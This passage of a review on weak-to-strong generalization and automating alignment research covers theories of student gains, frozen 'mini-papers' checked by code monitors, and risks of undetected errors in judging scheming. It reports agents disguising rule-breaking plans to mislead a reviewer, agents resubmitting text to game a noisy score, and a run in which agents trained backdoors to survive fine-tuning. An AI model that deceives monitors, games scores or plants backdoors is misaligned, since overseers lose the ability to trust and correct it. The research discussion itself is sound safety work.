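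The theorem doesn't cover the methods that agents found. Those methods change the labels, resample the data or combine students, so the student is no longer the closest match to the teacher, and misfit can be misleading. In the simplified coding example for the posterior method, the program overruled half of the teacher's labels and lowered their accuracy from 70% to 50%. With labels of 0 and 1, the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.50, so the formula gives an error of at most −0.20, which is impossible. A user without gold labels would see only the large misfit and might mistake it for a large gain.

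### Similarity between teacher and student

Misfit is available only after training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looks for something that predicts the gain beforehand, which is how similar the teacher and the untrained student are. Two accurate models will agree on most items just because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

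Suppose both models get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to its answers.

Goel and colleagues tested 12 model pairs on 15 tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The less similar the teacher and student were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between the teacher and the untrained student. After controlling for those differences, the correlation was still statistically significant but fell to −0.35, so similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

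The proposed explanation for the pattern is that each model has knowledge the other lacks. The evidence comes from comparing each student with its teacher and with the same strong model trained on gold labels. On items that the gold-trained model got right and the teacher got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, and those correct answers must come from the strong model's own knowledge. On items that the teacher got right and the gold-trained model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned something from the teacher.

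This suggests that agents' methods that rely heavily on the strong model's own predictions should do well on items of the first kind but lose much of the benefit on the second. They should therefore transfer worse to tasks where the teacher has a lot of knowledge that the student lacks. Nobody appears to have tested this. All the runs in the study used the confidence loss, so they can't be used to compare different methods.

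The measure is also harder to use on a new task that has no gold labels. Observed agreement can be computed without them, but chance agreement depends on how often each model is right. A user would have to estimate each model's accuracy from its confidence, which could be miscalibrated.

### Theories from 2026

Several more recent theories focus on what the student learned in pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests this idea on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, copies saved at different stages of pretraining. The researchers trained each checkpoint on weak labels to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Students from early checkpoints did not beat their teachers, but those from later checkpoints did, and the gains eventually levelled off.

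The gains correlated closely with how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the model's activations. In one case, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation, and overall it was a better predictor than pretraining loss. This is less surprising given that the students in this experiment were linear classifiers on top of frozen models, so probe accuracy measured something very similar to the outcome. Probe accuracy could still be a useful check before moving a method to a new model, but it requires gold labels, at least from a related task.

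*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a student that has partially learned the relevant feature. Pretraining has narrowed the feature down to a small set of possible directions, and the weak labels are used to identify the right one. The number of training examples needed depends on the size of that set. If inputs have 10,000 dimensions but pretraining has narrowed the search to 100, the student needs on the order of 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

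They also prove that the student keeps its other abilities under certain conditions, whereas standard fine-tuning can damage abilities that resemble the one it trains. Both results concern small two-layer networks, and the experiments use synthetic data.

Other theories give different reasons for the student's success. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) attributes it to early stopping, because the student learns the useful parts of the teacher's labels before the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories assumed a larger student, stronger regularisation or early stopping. It then studies a teacher and a student that can learn exactly the same functions, with the student trained to the end. These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, since a student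 could beat its teacher for several reasons, but they imply different conditions to check before relying on a method.

### Whether any explanation predicts transfer

None of these explanations predicts which of the agents' methods will work on a new task. They mostly describe when plain training succeeds for a given teacher and student. But someone choosing between the CCS method and the confidence curriculum has the same teacher and student either way.

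Explanations of the individual methods look more promising, though they are much less general. Knowing what each method relies on makes definite predictions possible. For example, as the strong model's guesses get worse, the posterior method should fail first, while the confidence curriculum should hardly change.

Testing such predictions would take relatively little work. Researchers could take the five methods with published pseudocode and a dozen new datasets, and use each theory to rank the methods on each dataset before anyone scores them. A random ranking of five methods has only a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely correct, so a few correct rankings would be impressive. Researchers should also compare the theories with the simplest forecast, that the methods will finish in the same order as they did on chat. If no theory beats that forecast, the theories add little information beyond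 the scores.

### Descriptions fixed before scoring

Anyone who has seen a method's score can easily make up an explanation that fits it. In the August 2026 study, agents therefore had to write a "mini-paper" on each method before training it. Each mini-paper gave the motivation, at least five related works, the loss as an equation, the data source and the training settings, but no results. The system froze the text before any score existed and published it unchanged with the score.

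One monitor read the code to check that the method followed the rules. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the mini-paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. An agent that edited the code afterwards had to get approval again.

This is good evidence about what each method does, although Chen and colleagues found eight cases in which agents tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. It is much weaker evidence about why a method works. Every mini-paper gives a reason to expect success, so the winner among some 150 methods will always come with a rationale that its score seems to confirm. To test the rationale, agents would have to make riskier predictions, such as which benchmark will improve most or what will happen if they remove a particular component.

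The descriptions can also be hard to read. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both involved training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The researcher called this "consistency training for honesty under pressure", while the agent called its version "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". The agent's addition is fairly simple. Some training examples contain a true statement and others a false one in an otherwise identical prompt, so the model learns to correct the false statement rather than contradict everything.

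A stricter test of a description would be to give it to a second agent that has never seen the code, have that agent rebuild the method, and score the rebuilt version. If the score drops sharply, the description has left out something important. This would roughly double the training compute, so it would make the most sense for the few best methods.

### A saturated score and better research

In one run by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, agents had to train a backdoor into a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The backdoor had to survive further random fine-tuning without harming the model's general ability. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score stopped being useful. They then built harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoors survive.

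The team considers this run by far its most successful. It thinks the agents were free to pursue what the researchers wanted because they could no longer raise the score. A repeat with one fewer agent went similarly. By contrast, when agents on another task had a noisy score that they could still raise, they resubmitted the same text, hoping for a lucky result.

The run suggests that agents can sometimes improve a poor measure if they gain nothing by raising their score on the existing one. It doesn't show that agents do better without scores, because these agents still used scores, which they had designed themselves. The task also made it fairly obvious what a harder test would look like. It is much less obvious how an agent would build a harder test of whether a student has learned what its supervisor wants.

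The agents' language got worse as the run went on, which the team says happens in all of its runs. A typical title from late in this run was about a "meta-alone non-contrastive" data point that completes a grid of conditions. The researchers thought the agents were doing sensible things but still had to check, and the agents' descriptions made that difficult. Mini-papers with fixed sections would probably help, since an agent that has to state its loss function and data sources can't rely entirely on private shorthand.

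### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is much more fundamental than unclear writing. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the alignment research for the next generation of models. People or agents then combine the results to judge whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that this judgment could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if none of the research agents is trying to cause harm.

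Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In physics, repeated experiments eventually exposed errors like the belief in an ether that carries light, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

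Results are also hard to combine, because those that look independent may share an assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all come out favourably. Each favourable result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it is not. If the studies are treated as independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on a mistaken assumption and would have come out favourably either way, the chance of scheming is about 1.3%, roughly 50 times higher. Tests of oversight methods share the assumption that a method will behave the same way on tasks nobody can label as on tasks somebody can.

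The natural reply is to automate only research that people can check with a score. Chen and colleagues argue that flawed human judgment could not let a bad method through in their study, because they used benchmarks chosen in advance to decide whether a method worked. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that automated experiments could help test and improve how people evaluate research that is harder to check. Similarly, Anthropic hopes that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, researchers could use it to train models on less clear-cut tasks, such as planning a research project.

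This reply seems right about the search itself, since an agent can't raise its PGR by writing a persuasive explanation. But people still have to choose the benchmark, notice when agents are exploiting it, and decide what a high score implies for other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues count these among the judgments that are hard to check. They add that agents may eventually design the measures too, and that any flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that optimises it. Arcadia Impact's agents have already designed measures on a small scale. Anthropic's hope also depends on using a method where no score is available, and the score from the search can't justify doing so.

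Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such judgments with research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The outcomes are known, but the model can't have memorised them. Researchers could adapt this for weak-to-strong experiments by having a weak model label which of several proposed experiments succeeded and training a stronger model on those labels. The gold labels would come from the experiments' real outcomes. This would be much closer to the intended use than judging chat replies, but it would still cover only questions that someone has already answered.
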